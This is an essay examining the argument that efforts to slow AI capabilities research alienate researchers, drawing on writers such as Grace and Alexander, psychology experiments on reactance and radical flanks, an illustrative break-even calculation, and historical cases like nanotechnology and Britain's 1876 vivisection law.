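# Do attempts to slow research turn researchers into adversaries and cost the safety community influence?

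## Why some in AI safety feared making enemies of researchers

The AI safety community consists of people whose main aim is to prevent catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI. Some work at universities, charities and government bodies, and many work at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Some of their work is political and some is technical, such as research on alignment, the problem of making a powerful system pursue the goals its makers intended. Far more people work on capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable rather than safer.

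Many in the AI safety community think that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them, which gives them an obvious reason to try to slow capabilities research. Yet for years most of the community did not try, and some members advised others against it. Their reasons included rivalry with China, doubts that any law would work, and the alienation argument. According to this argument, the safety community needed the goodwill of AI researchers and would lose it as soon as it tried to stop their work. It needed the researchers as recruits and colleagues, and they would have to install whatever safeguards it invented.

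### What counts as slowing research

"Slowing down AI" can refer to many different policies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2022) includes three kinds of slowdown. Progress can slow in general, as it would if funding fell. Effort can shift away from the work that leads most directly to dangerous systems. Or researchers can halt a whole category of work until they are highly confident that it is safe, which for some systems might mean never resuming.

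Grace suspected that the idea of slowing AI research made people picture sabotage or terrorism. Most of the measures on her list are more ordinary. A person can decline to do capabilities research, or talk a colleague or funder out of it. Campaigners can bargain with, pay or publicly shame people who will not listen. Scientists who already fear their own work can organise and agree in advance on conditions for stopping. Journals can withhold details, as the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged in the 1940s to keep nuclear results from helping Germany. Governments can restrict the production and sale of the computer chips that AI needs.

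For the alienation argument, the most important difference among these ways of slowing research is whether researchers consent. Researchers in the field agree to a voluntary pause themselves, while a law, funder or regulator sets an imposed restriction whether or not they agree. Many cases fall in between. For example, nobody compels a scientist to stop when her friends begin to disapprove of her job, but she may well resent them more than she would resent a regulator's paperwork.

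### The argument in five steps

People who make the argument tend to state its first half, that researchers will be angry, and leave the rest unsaid. In full it runs like this:

1. Researchers take an attempt to slow their work as an attack.
2. Their hostility reaches the whole safety community, including people who never asked for a slowdown.
3. Safety depends on researchers, who do the safety work, adopt the safeguards and advise governments.
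4. So the safety community loses influence over later decisions, meaning the power to affect what laboratories, funders and governments do after the first dispute.
5. That loss outweighs whatever delay the attempt achieved.

Each step in this argument can fail even if the others hold. Researchers may dislike a rule without resenting the people who proposed it, or they may resent outside campaigners and still work happily with their own laboratory's safety team. Whether safety depends on researchers depends on how much power they have, so that claim is weaker where governments take advice from others or where the law makes laboratories adopt safeguards that their staff detest. The last step weighs the benefit of delay against the harm from ill will, so someone can accept all the earlier steps and still favour a slowdown. A delay of ten years might be worth a lot of ill will, though one of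 six weeks probably would not be.

### Who made it

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, bluntly expressed the fear of making enemies of researchers in an early online exchange. One participant expected that any method of slowing the research would antagonise most AI researchers and gain very little time, so it would be better to form alliances with them. Another argued that AI researchers had far more power than the people worried about AI, and that their opinions of AI safety then ranged from indifference to sympathy. Once they heard that safety people meant to obstruct them, the indifferent would become opponents, and the sympathetic would decide that safety people were hostile to them and withdraw their support.

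The same participant likened open talk of slowing AI to open talk of toppling a totalitarian regime. Another participant sharply objected that AI researchers are not tyrants but scientists who have watched ill-informed campaigns against genetically modified crops, vaccines and nuclear power, and that they are the people who will solve the problems of AI safety. Besides some arithmetic about where extra effort would achieve the most, the exchange gave two different reasons for caution. The first participant feared that researchers could harm the safety community, while the second thought the community should treat them better.

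Organisations also took care not to seem to want to slow research. When the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called prominent people who worried about AI Luddites, the Future of Life Institute replied in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites*. The institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks from technology, said the goal of its movement was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation", and pointed to $10 million from Elon Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation for research towards that goal. The institute may simply have meant what it said, but a group that expected researchers to turn against anyone who hinted at slowing research would have written much the same thing.

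Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, gave the fullest statement of this fear in 2022 on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one "fossil fuel community", went to the same parties and regarded each other as colleagues in slightly different lines of work. He wrote that AI really was like that. The safety community had founded, staffed or funded the companies it would be campaigning against. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI had warned at its launch about how much damage human-level AI might do. Safety researchers who left OpenAI had started Anthropic, and by Alexander's account most of its $580 million in new funding came from effective altruists and from rationalists, a neighbouring movement concerned with clear reasoning.

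Alexander listed what the safety community stood to lose if it "declared war". The companies funded safety teams that did good work, and gave them access to the newest models. The community also hoped to recruit students, academics and open-source programmers outside the companies. These people were neutral or friendly, but might come to see the community "the way that Texas oilmen think of environmentalists". Alexander also knew of a team trying to get the companies to agree on a common policy for publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had sometimes said that he might slow down once superintelligence was close. Alexander thought the case for turning on the companies was "pretty slim" compared with these potential losses.

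He also made a separate argument, about racing. A campaign of shame would hurt the companies most able to feel shame, which in 2022 he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and firms that cared less would take the lead. He asked whether people would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048, and said that he had made up the first two dates. This argument would hold just as well if the campaign offended no researchers.

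Alexander was also less opposed to slowing research than his conclusion suggests. He granted that European rules on genetically modified crops and American rules on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. He said he would set aside his libertarian views and accept rules that let only three big companies research human-level AI, very slowly, provided the companies agreed. He feared a slowdown against the researchers' will.

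Alexander's oil comparison supports his argument less than it seems to. Texas oilmen may loathe environmentalists, but environmentalists do not need oilmen to design wind turbines and have won plenty of laws without them. The safety community of 2022 did need the frontier labs, for models to study and for salaries. The essay's argument depends on that need, and hostility matters only because of it. Alexander described the existing goodwill and guessed at how it might be lost, but he had no example of a campaign that had lost it.

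Grace quotes a rougher version from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI alignment. Byrnes thought that regulation to slow research would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research. He also expected the attempt to leave AI researchers seeing safety people "as their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". In a comment, Byrnes described how this happens in a single conversation. A campaigner accuses a researcher of hastening the apocalypse, and the researcher tells the campaigner to go away. The next campaigner has a better argument, but the researcher thinks he has already heard it and that it was stupid.

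Byrnes wanted to treat capabilities researchers as "future allies" and win them over with patient explanation. He wrote that, if he had a magic wand, he might wish for the top researchers to stop, at least until safety had made more progress, and he thought one could speak more directly to people who already accepted the danger. He also worried that a movement that engaged in sabotage would attract the wrong members. Much of this is an argument against insulting researchers, and it doesn't settle what effect a polite request to stop, or ordinary legislation, would have.

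Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could cause human extinction, was concerned about alienating the heads of the leading AI labs. Grace cites him for the worry that spreading fear about AI would turn those labs against the safety community. He wrote in August 2022 that this was his main reason for not having connected the danger of extinction with the AI labs earlier, and for telling others not to. He expected the public to be powerless against the heads of the labs. The alienation argument had a drawback here, because it led a leading advocate to hold back part of his warning.

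Yudkowsky has since changed course. *Why a research ban that seems extreme*, on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that AI research "would slow down a lot if it were illegal", and more so if the authorities pursued underground work as they would pursue someone enriching uranium in a garage. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* now raises the older worry about Yudkowsky himself. It reproaches safety activists for stirring up hostility and cites his public remark to Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would throw Hegseth away like used toilet paper if they could. Its main complaint is that hardly anyone on the safety side objected.

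These writers worried about making enemies of different people. Alexander had in mind the companies and a whole profession of potential recruits, Byrnes the individual researcher one is talking to, and Yudkowsky a handful of executives. Different evidence would therefore bear on each concern. A survey in which most AI researchers favoured more caution would weaken Alexander's version but barely affect Yudkowsky's. A friendly chief executive would do little to ease Alexander's concern if graduate students had stopped applying to safety programmes.

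### The precedent of nanotechnology

By 2022 there had been few attempts to slow AI research, so there were few failures to learn from. The safety community did have a rough precedent in molecular nanotechnology, which one of the community's main funders had looked into.

In 1981 K. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, argued in a scientific journal that chemists who could design proteins could use them to make molecule-sized machines, which would build better machines, and eventually materials and devices to exact atomic specifications. He took the idea to a general audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986), calling it nanotechnology. With his wife, Christine Peterson, he set up the Foresight Institute to promote the field. According to the historian W. Patrick McCray in *California Dreamin’*, magazines and newspapers gave Drexler extensive coverage, and Silicon Valley programmers, who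 liked the thought of handling atoms as they handled bits, became some of nanotechnology's staunchest supporters.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler also warned that a machine able to build almost anything could build copies of itself, and that these copies might escape and multiply until they had consumed the living world. He called this "grey goo", and the phrase became better known than the engineering. Adam Keiper writes in The New Atlantis that Drexler's vision led people including the novelist Michael Crichton and the software entrepreneur Bill Joy to warn of nanotechnological nightmares. In a 2000 essay, Joy said that humanity should give up developing such technologies.

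Drexler did no traditional laboratory research, and McCray thinks this and the publicity made him controversial. By the early 1990s he was attracting scorn from fellow scientists as well as praise. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2001 that Drexler's molecular assemblers could never work, because the fingers that moved the atoms would be made of atoms too and would be too fat and too sticky for the job. In a published exchange two years later, he accused Drexler and the people around him of frightening children.

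By then the money had gone to other kinds of research. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal programme that paid for chemistry and materials science. According to McCray, the scientists and officials who put it together had largely ignored Drexler's contributions. Half a century after Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture, which enthusiasts treat as the field's founding text, Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. Even the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council, an official scientific adviser, had called for in 2006 had received none.

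Richard Jones, who wrote a book on nanotechnology, disputed the claim that chemists had hijacked a programme meant for Drexler. In a comment on Keiper's article, he called that account "hugely misleading at almost every point". He argued that water and heat behave so differently at the molecular scale that tiny gears and cogs were the wrong lesson to take from biology. He also estimated that the United States accounted for between a quarter and a third of the world's nanotechnology, and thought the quarrel over Drexler was irrelevant in China, Korea and Japan, where people had simply followed the technology where it led. If Jones is right, the chemists excluded Drexler much less out of resentment than his admirers suppose, and more because they thought he was wrong.

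Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, published Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* in April 2017. The report studied how young fields grow, and Muehlhauser chose its cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in mid-2016. He paired nanotechnology with cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine will revive them) because both fields had grown very slowly and seemed to him to have made the same mistakes. Their advocates sought popular attention before they had done much technical work. They were also dismissive of the established sciences closest to their own fields, chemistry for nanotechnology and cryobiology for cryonics, where they might have found both talent and money.

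The established scientists responded with what Muehlhauser calls "boundary work", efforts to settle who counts as a scientist in a field. His examples come from cryonics. Cryobiologists called the cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also rewrote the bylaws of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out, and passed over colleagues with links to cryonics for promotion. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. They also urged the California board that oversees undertakers to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down.

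The safety community was writing popular books about superintelligence, so it had reason to study how a scientific community had defended itself. But Muehlhauser hedged his account heavily. The cryonics details come from a cryonicist, who may be biased. Both fields may have stayed small just because their basic claims are doubtful, and Muehlhauser wrote in the account, which Open Philanthropy published, that he was very uncertain whether the feuds had made much difference.

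A larger limit of the Drexler case is that he promoted nanotechnology and never tried to slow or restrict it. He raised money for the research and gave prizes to the people who did it. His story shows how a field can shut out people who alarm the public about it or disparage its members, but it can't show how researchers respond to attempts to restrict their work.

Muehlhauser's longest case, on bioethics, suggests instead that outsiders can gain influence over a profession even when many of its members resent them. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants and research scandals then raised questions that doctors had little wish to spend time on, and theologians and philosophers took them up. These outsiders tended to be more cautious than doctors about new medical powers, and many doctors resented them, but this made little difference.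 When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were the available experts, and they had a lasting effect on the law. They also took over the teaching of medical ethics. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Robert Baker's figures: in 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and by 1984, 84 per cent of schools did. Philanthropists spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million in total.

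Muehlhauser warned that his summary of this history, too, could be substantially wrong. If it is roughly right, a group can irritate a profession and still write many of its rules, as long as the profession has neglected the subject and the government wants advice on it. The alienation argument rests on the assumption that governments will turn to the researchers for that advice.

### What to ask of a real case

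A proper test needs cases in which people tried to slow research. Biology has at least five: experiments on live animals in Victorian Britain, recombinant DNA in the 1970s, genetically modified crops in Europe, research that makes viruses more dangerous, and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in known life). AI has been another since 2023. The same four questions apply to each case.

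Whether a slowdown alienates researchers depends on who seeks it and how. Researchers who call a voluntary pause are hardly under attack, though colleagues who never agreed to it may feel that they are. The alienation argument is about outsiders who seek a slowdown through a legislature.

Counter-mobilisation, when researchers organise to resist or undo a restriction, is a stronger sign that they have turned hostile than complaints about paperwork, which are not enough on their own. It also matters whether their anger fell only on those who had asked for the restriction or also on moderate critics who had not, and whether the researchers had been friendly in the first place, since people who were already opponents cannot be alienated.

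Judging whether a restriction was worth the lost goodwill requires knowing how long it held. A rule can also stay in force on paper while the work continues under another name or in another country.

The hardest question is who shaped later decisions. Critics who lose their committee seats have lost influence, in line with the argument, but those whose safeguards become routine practice have kept it, however much researchers dislike them. Most cases also require a judgment about what the same critics would have achieved by staying friendly, for which there is no archival record.

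## Testing the argument: objections, experiments and a calculation

### Does a restriction make researchers hostile?

The alienation argument assumes that researchers will take an attempt to slow their work as an attack. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, offered some theory for this psychological claim in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017). He divided the ways of getting AI researchers to build safer systems into extrinsic and intrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures, such as government regulations, constrain or reward researchers from outside, whatever they want. Intrinsic measures make them want to build safe systems. He thought earlier writers had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones mattered at least as much.

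Baum argued that people's feelings about an extrinsic measure can decide whether it works. Most dog owners obey laws that require them to clean up after their dogs, even though the authorities rarely enforce these laws. But a constitutional ban on burning the American flag might lead people to burn more flags in protest. Baum feared a similar reaction to AI regulation. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the argument, regulation could lead researchers to look for ways around it, so it would be better to use intrinsic measures, alone or alongside regulation.

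Some of the intrinsic measures in that summary are gentle, such as conferences where researchers openly favour safe AI. Others rely on outside pressure, since researchers want money from carmakers and the armed forces, which want AI they can depend on. Another idea was to get researchers to declare publicly that they cared about safety, then remind them whenever they acted otherwise, in the hope that the discomfort would lead them to believe what they had said. Researchers who recognised this tactic might resent it more than a regulation.

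Baum counts stigma against harmful AI as an intrinsic measure, along with respected messengers and careful framing, so his distinction doesn't separate campaigners from the researchers' friends. Alexander and Byrnes feared roughly this kind of stigma. Baum drew his evidence from outside AI because there was little research at the time on how to promote safe AI. *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (2024) applies a similar idea to AI developers. It predicts that sanctions will weaken developers' own motivation to behave responsibly and that rewards, such as bounties for finding flaws, will strengthen it. This prediction comes from general theories of motivation and still needs to be tested.

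Psychologists have run many experiments on how people respond to restrictions in general. Some found reactance, the tendency to resist a threat to a freedom and to value that freedom more. In an early study, people rated a record much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift. But other psychologists found that people often persuade themselves that a restriction is good. To reconcile these findings, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that people rationalise restrictions that are certain and resist those that might not take effect.

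In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read a passage in which experts concluded that lower speed limits would make cities safer. A control group read nothing more. Another group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. A third group read that the law still needed a majority vote, which it would probably get. Compared with the control group, students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably. Students who thought it could still fail viewed them less favourably, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both effects appeared only among students who drove often.

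A second experiment tested how 258 people in the United States responded to a ban on using a phone while driving. Compared with participants who had read of no ban, those who thought the ban was certain said that phoning at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who thought it might still fail said that phoning mattered more, even when the chance of failure was small. Participants who read the same things about India showed no such pattern, which makes it unlikely that the others were simply treating the need for a vote as a sign that the ban was a bad idea.

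Laurin and colleagues count a restriction as uncertain if it exempts some people, needs further approval, is hard to enforce or could face repeal. Nearly every proposal to limit AI research fits that description. If researchers react as drivers do, they will be angriest while the campaign is under way, and a campaign that runs for years without winning will do the most damage. A law that passes and looks permanent may cause less resentment than the threat of one. This is a much stronger reason to avoid long, hopeless campaigns than to avoid campaigning at all.

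Much larger studies suggest the same. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, combined survey data on 49,674 people with six experiments on another 4,629. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), the surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, seatbelt laws in the United States and stricter speed limits in the Netherlands. In the experiments, British and German participants considered measures such as a vaccine mandate and a tax on meat. Half read that the measure was about to take effect, and half that it had been in force for a year.

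In both the surveys and the experiments, people resisted a rule more before it took effect than afterwards. The researchers attribute this to people thinking first about what they will lose, and later more about what society gains. Participants objected less when the researchers described the social benefits in advance.

A good reason for a restriction doesn't always reduce reactance much, though. In *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, participants who faced a legitimate restriction reported almost as much reactance as those who faced an illegitimate one (3.78 against 3.84, with 2.19 in a control group). Compulsion doesn't always increase reactance either. *Turning Restriction Into Change* found no significant difference between mandatory and voluntary versions of an environmental scheme, but with only about 110 participants it could easily have missed one. *Response to restrictive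 policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up to the driving experiments, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction. This finding is of little use to people campaigning for a pause, because a campaign draws attention to the restriction.

A driver who loses a few minutes on the way to work gives up far less than a scientist who has to abandon a project, and perhaps a career, so drivers' reactions are a poor guide to how scientists would react. Laurin and colleagues themselves doubted that people would rationalise every restriction, however certain, and gave the example of a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages from now on. Scientists also have professional societies and contacts in government, so a law that looks final to an undergraduate may look reversible to them.

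The alienation argument also depends on how researchers would feel about a proposal's supporters, which these experiments did not measure. In the driving experiments, participants rated the restriction, or the freedom it took away. Nobody asked them what they thought of the people who had proposed it, or whether they would work with those people afterwards. The evidence for anger at a proposal is decent, but whether researchers would hold a lasting grudge against its supporters is still a guess.

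### Does the hostility reach the moderates?

Many people in the safety community have never campaigned for a slowdown, so they lose influence only if researchers blame them for what others have demanded. Scholars of social movements have studied a related question, the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's radical wing affects support for its moderates. Radicals may make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they may discredit the whole movement.

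Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. The second group was always a peaceful organisation that held demonstrations outside factory farms, but the first group's aims and methods varied between readers. It wanted either to improve conditions on farms or to end all human consumption of animals. Its members either marched and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused meat lorries with blood and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, had the same design but used climate groups, and its radicals damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

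In the animal rights experiment, radical methods cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale, but raised support for the peaceful organisation from 5.01 to 5.25. In the climate experiment, support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a hundred-point scale. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

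Radical aims had no reliable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. This result is the more relevant one for AI, because most people who want to slow AI research combine a drastic aim with ordinary methods such as open letters and lobbying. If it carries over, they don't change support for the moderates much, but they do reduce their own. In the animal rights experiment, a radical aim cut a group's own support from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical methods caused.

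Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in a real protest. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, and the researchers surveyed the public before and after, with a sample of 1,415. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund, which pays for climate protest, converts this rise into 2.02 million extra supporters. It is hard to be sure of that figure, since other news may also have moved opinion between the surveys.

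Other researchers have looked for a radical flank effect without finding one. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, protests such as blocking public transport lowered support for the activists and for climate policies, and did not raise support for a moderate group. The harm to the cause is also disputed. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme protest reduced support for the activists but not for climate action.

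Dasch, Bellm and colleagues report two experiments in *The Radical Flank*. A radical flank raised support for moderates in one and lowered support for the radicals in the other. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, discussed in Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, found many positive effects but also negative ones, which were more common where protesters used violence.

*They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists won more public support by actively distancing themselves from radicals. A safety team at a frontier lab could also distance itself from radicals, though opponents of a slowdown would then quote its statements.

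All of this research studied the public, but the alienation argument is about researchers. People who read about two climate groups in an online survey are spectators, while an AI researcher who hears of a proposed halt is more like an employee of the fossil fuel company. Nobody asked those employees what they thought of the peaceful group. They might have been glad to have reasonable people to talk to, or they might have stopped distinguishing between the two groups.

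Simpson and colleagues thought that moderates might lose support if opponents convinced the public that moderates and radicals were one faction, so a movement's opponents have an interest in blurring the difference. Something like this happened to AI safety before it had much of a radical wing. The think tank that called the movement's leading figures Luddites included Bill Gates among them, and the Future of Life Institute replied that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda under attack. Carefully avoiding talk of slowing research hadn't protected anyone from the label. But the attack didn't come from researchers, and those who had signed the institute's open letters presumably disagreed with it.

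### How much does the safety community need researchers?

The next two steps of the alienation argument are that safety depends on AI researchers, and that the safety community loses influence over later decisions when it loses their goodwill. Grace objects that this assumes two separate camps, when the safety community and AI researchers overlap a good deal. Surveys have found that many AI researchers agree that AI could cause human extinction, and presumably none of them wants it to. In her view, anyone who pushes for caution is cooperating with those researchers.

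Sharing the worry makes a researcher less likely to be hostile, but she can still oppose a particular remedy, such as a law or a pause. She may believe that her own laboratory is the careful one and that a pause would hand the lead to somebody worse.

Grace also objects to the idea that asking for slower progress means "defecting" against capabilities researchers, many of whom are friends of the safety community. In game theory, to defect is to stop cooperating for private gain, and in ordinary speech the word suggests treachery. Grace argues that researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so asking them to be more careful doesn't betray them. If the worry is that researchers would retaliate, she thinks safety people should say "we might get punished" instead of "we shouldn't defect". She also thinks that talking about defection can itself do harm, just as someone who describes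 every evening with friends as "cheating on my partner" gives the partner a reason to feel hurt.

Grace is persuasive about the ethics, but this doesn't settle the strategy. An employee who reports a fraud betrays nobody, but she would still be wise to ask whether her employer will sack her. Similarly, researchers may stop cooperating whether or not they have a right to feel wronged. Fear of this punishment is still a reason to hold back, but unlike betrayal, which would count against a campaign even if it had no bad consequences, punishment counts only for the harm it does, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

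Grace's other reply is that people are too quick to say "we". Even if campaigning would cost the safety community its friendships, many people outside it have a stake in AI and could campaign instead. A trade union or a church has no special relationship with AI laboratories to lose. The campaigners also don't have to be American. Grace had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and says that corresponding with the hundred or so who replied was much like corresponding with Americans.

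Outsiders would not need much technical knowledge to slow research either. Grace points out that ignorant regulations slow industries down all the time, usually by accident, and that people with no idea how genetic engineering works have held it back just by disliking it. The safety community therefore depends on researchers more for some goals than for others. A government can forbid the training of a new model without help from the engineers who planned it, but a safeguard inside the model requires the engineers to build it and keep it working.

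This division of labour has two weaknesses. The safety community can't control what outsiders demand, and researchers who don't distinguish it from those outsiders will blame it anyway. The second problem also weakens the case for silence. If a union will campaign regardless, and researchers will blame everyone who worries about AI, the safety community keeps little goodwill by staying quiet.

How much influence is at stake depends on who makes the decisions. Grace guessed, on little evidence by her own account, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would be enough for a decent slowdown. If she is right, the feelings of ordinary researchers matter less than Alexander supposed, and those of a few executives matter more. Most of Baum's intrinsic measures, by contrast, need goodwill throughout the profession, because they rely on such things as messengers whom researchers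 respect. Even a law requiring a safeguard will work badly if engineers try hard to evade it.

### Is the delay worth the cost?

In the early online exchange among effective altruists, one commenter used arithmetic to argue that slowing research would be a poor use of effort even if it offended no one.

The commenter first doubted that slower AI would be safer. If advanced AI could reduce other dangers, getting it sooner would shorten humanity's exposure to them. It would also arrive when the world had less computing hardware, which might make the change less disruptive. Suppose there is a 60% chance that slowing down is the right direction, and that it would do as much good if right as harm if wrong. Its expected benefit is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times what it would be if slowing down were certain to be right.

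The commenter also argued that AI research as a whole was orders of magnitude larger than safety research, so the same extra effort would make far more difference to safety research. The commenter concluded from these two points that working on safety was at least hundreds of times more effective than trying to change the speed of progress, and that it was "not at all worthwhile" to put safety work at risk for a slowdown.

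Another participant thought that the difference in size between safety research and general research might favour slowing down. Suppose the same effort could either raise safety research from $1 million to $10 million or cut general research from $10 billion to $9.9 billion. The cut involves about eleven times as much money as the increase. Someone replied that research has diminishing returns, because people solve the easy problems first, so the first few million dollars in a field achieve far more than the same sum added to billions. Someone else pointed out that this isn't true of every problem, because some have a threshold below which effort achieves little.

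The first part of the commenter's arithmetic depends heavily on the odds. At 90:10 a slowdown keeps four fifths of its value, and at 50:50 it has none. Grace's first guess was that trying to slow some AI research is probably a good idea. She conceded that fast progress might be safer in some ways, for example because safety research may work better on more advanced systems, and said such considerations could go either way.

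Grace also thinks that people underestimate how long a delay could last. She believes that regulation and public distaste have held many technologies back for much longer than the year or two sceptics often imagine. One of her examples is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which by her account lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example shows that a long delay is possible and that it can do terrible harm.

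Grace thinks even one extra year would be worth having. People could use it for safety research, and politics or public opinion might change enough to win more time.

### A break-even example

The commenter's arithmetic treats safety work and slowing research as competing uses of effort, but it leaves out any damage that a campaign to slow research does to safety work. A simple calculation can include that damage. Its numbers are all illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

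Suppose a campaign has a 20 per cent chance of winning a delay that would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, say from 10 per cent to 9. The expected gain is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points. Suppose the campaign also has a 50 per cent chance of antagonising researchers, which would lower the chance that laboratories adopt a certain safeguard from 60 per cent to 50. If adopted, the safeguard would cut the risk by 4 points. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 points, which equals the expected gain.

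In general, the campaign is worthwhile if its expected gain (the chance of winning times the value of the delay) is greater than its expected loss (the chance of antagonising researchers times the drop in adoption times the value of the safeguard). The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time, with gains and losses in percentage points of risk.

| Assumption changed | Gain | Loss | Net |
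|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Chance of winning is 10%, not 20% | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Chance of winning is 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Delay cuts risk by 0.5 points, not 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Delay cuts risk by 3 points | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.40 |
| Chance of antagonising researchers is 10%, not 50% | 0.20 | 0.04 | +0.16 |
| Chance of antagonising researchers is 100% | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
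| Adoption falls from 60% to 58%, not 50% | 0.20 | 0.04 | +0.16 |
| Adoption falls from 60% to 30% | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Safeguard cuts risk by 1 point, not 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| Safeguard cuts risk by 10 points | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

Doubling any one of these numbers doubles the gain or loss it belongs to, but some can change more than others. The chance of antagonising researchers starts at 50 per cent and can only double, so even certain hostility would bring the loss to no more than 0.4 points. The drop in adoption could grow from 10 percentage points to 60, which would raise the loss to 1.2. People on both sides argue mostly about whether researchers will be angry, but in this example it matters more what angry researchers do. If they adopt the safeguard anyway, the campaign does no harm however furious they are, but even mild annoyance does a great deal of harm if it leads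 them to quietly drop the safeguard.

Doubt about whether delay helps also greatly weakens the case for the campaign. At the commenter's odds of 60:40, the expected benefit of a successful delay falls from 1 point to 0.2, and the gain from the campaign falls to 0.04. The campaign would then break even only if success were certain.

The example also treats the chance of success and the chance of hostility as unrelated, which the driving experiments give some reason to doubt. Suppose researchers turn hostile after 60 per cent of failed campaigns but only 10 per cent of successful ones. With a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of hostility is still 50 per cent. Raising the chance of success to 40 per cent also lowers the chance of hostility to 40 per cent, so the net gain is 0.24 points instead of 0.20.

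It is also plausible that hostility is more likely after a success than after a failure, since researchers lose nothing when a campaign fails but some may lose their jobs when it succeeds. If hostility follows 10 per cent of failures and 60 per cent of successes, the original campaign has only a 20 per cent chance of causing it and comes out 0.12 points ahead.

A radical flank effect among researchers would help the campaign. If it had a 20 per cent chance of making the labs' own safety teams look reasonable, and so of raising adoption from 60 to 70 per cent, it would add 0.08 points. Campaigns by outsiders also change the calculation. If they would have a 25 per cent chance of antagonising researchers anyway, the safety community's campaign is responsible only for the rise from 25 to 50 per cent, and the loss it causes falls to 0.1 points. By the same reasoning, its benefit is only whatever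 it adds to the outsiders' chance of winning.

Nobody can look up how much risk a delay in AI would remove. The drop in adoption is easier to study, at least in other fields, because historians can check whether scientists who fought a restriction later accepted the safeguards its supporters wanted.

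## Animal experiments in Britain: the 1876 Act and the researchers' response

Britain's Cruelty to Animals Act of 1876 was the first law anywhere to regulate experiments on living animals. Critics of the experiments had demanded a law, and most physiologists opposed the one Parliament passed. They organised against it, and by 1883 an association they had helped found was vetting every application to experiment.

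### Two bills and a Royal Commission

In the early 1870s few people in Britain experimented on live animals. *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876* (Hamilton 2013) reports that the physiologist John Burdon Sanderson put the number of experimental physiologists at about fifteen. In 1873 he and several colleagues published a laboratory handbook "for beginners" that gave no instructions on anaesthetics. Burdon Sanderson later explained that they had taken the use of anaesthetics for granted. Opponents of vivisection (experiments on live animals) thought the omission showed indifference to pain.

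Doctors were divided too. In 1874 a French physiologist injected dogs with alcohol and absinthe at a meeting of the British Medical Association in Norwich. Some doctors disrupted the demonstration, and the president of the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland cut one dog loose and called the magistrates.

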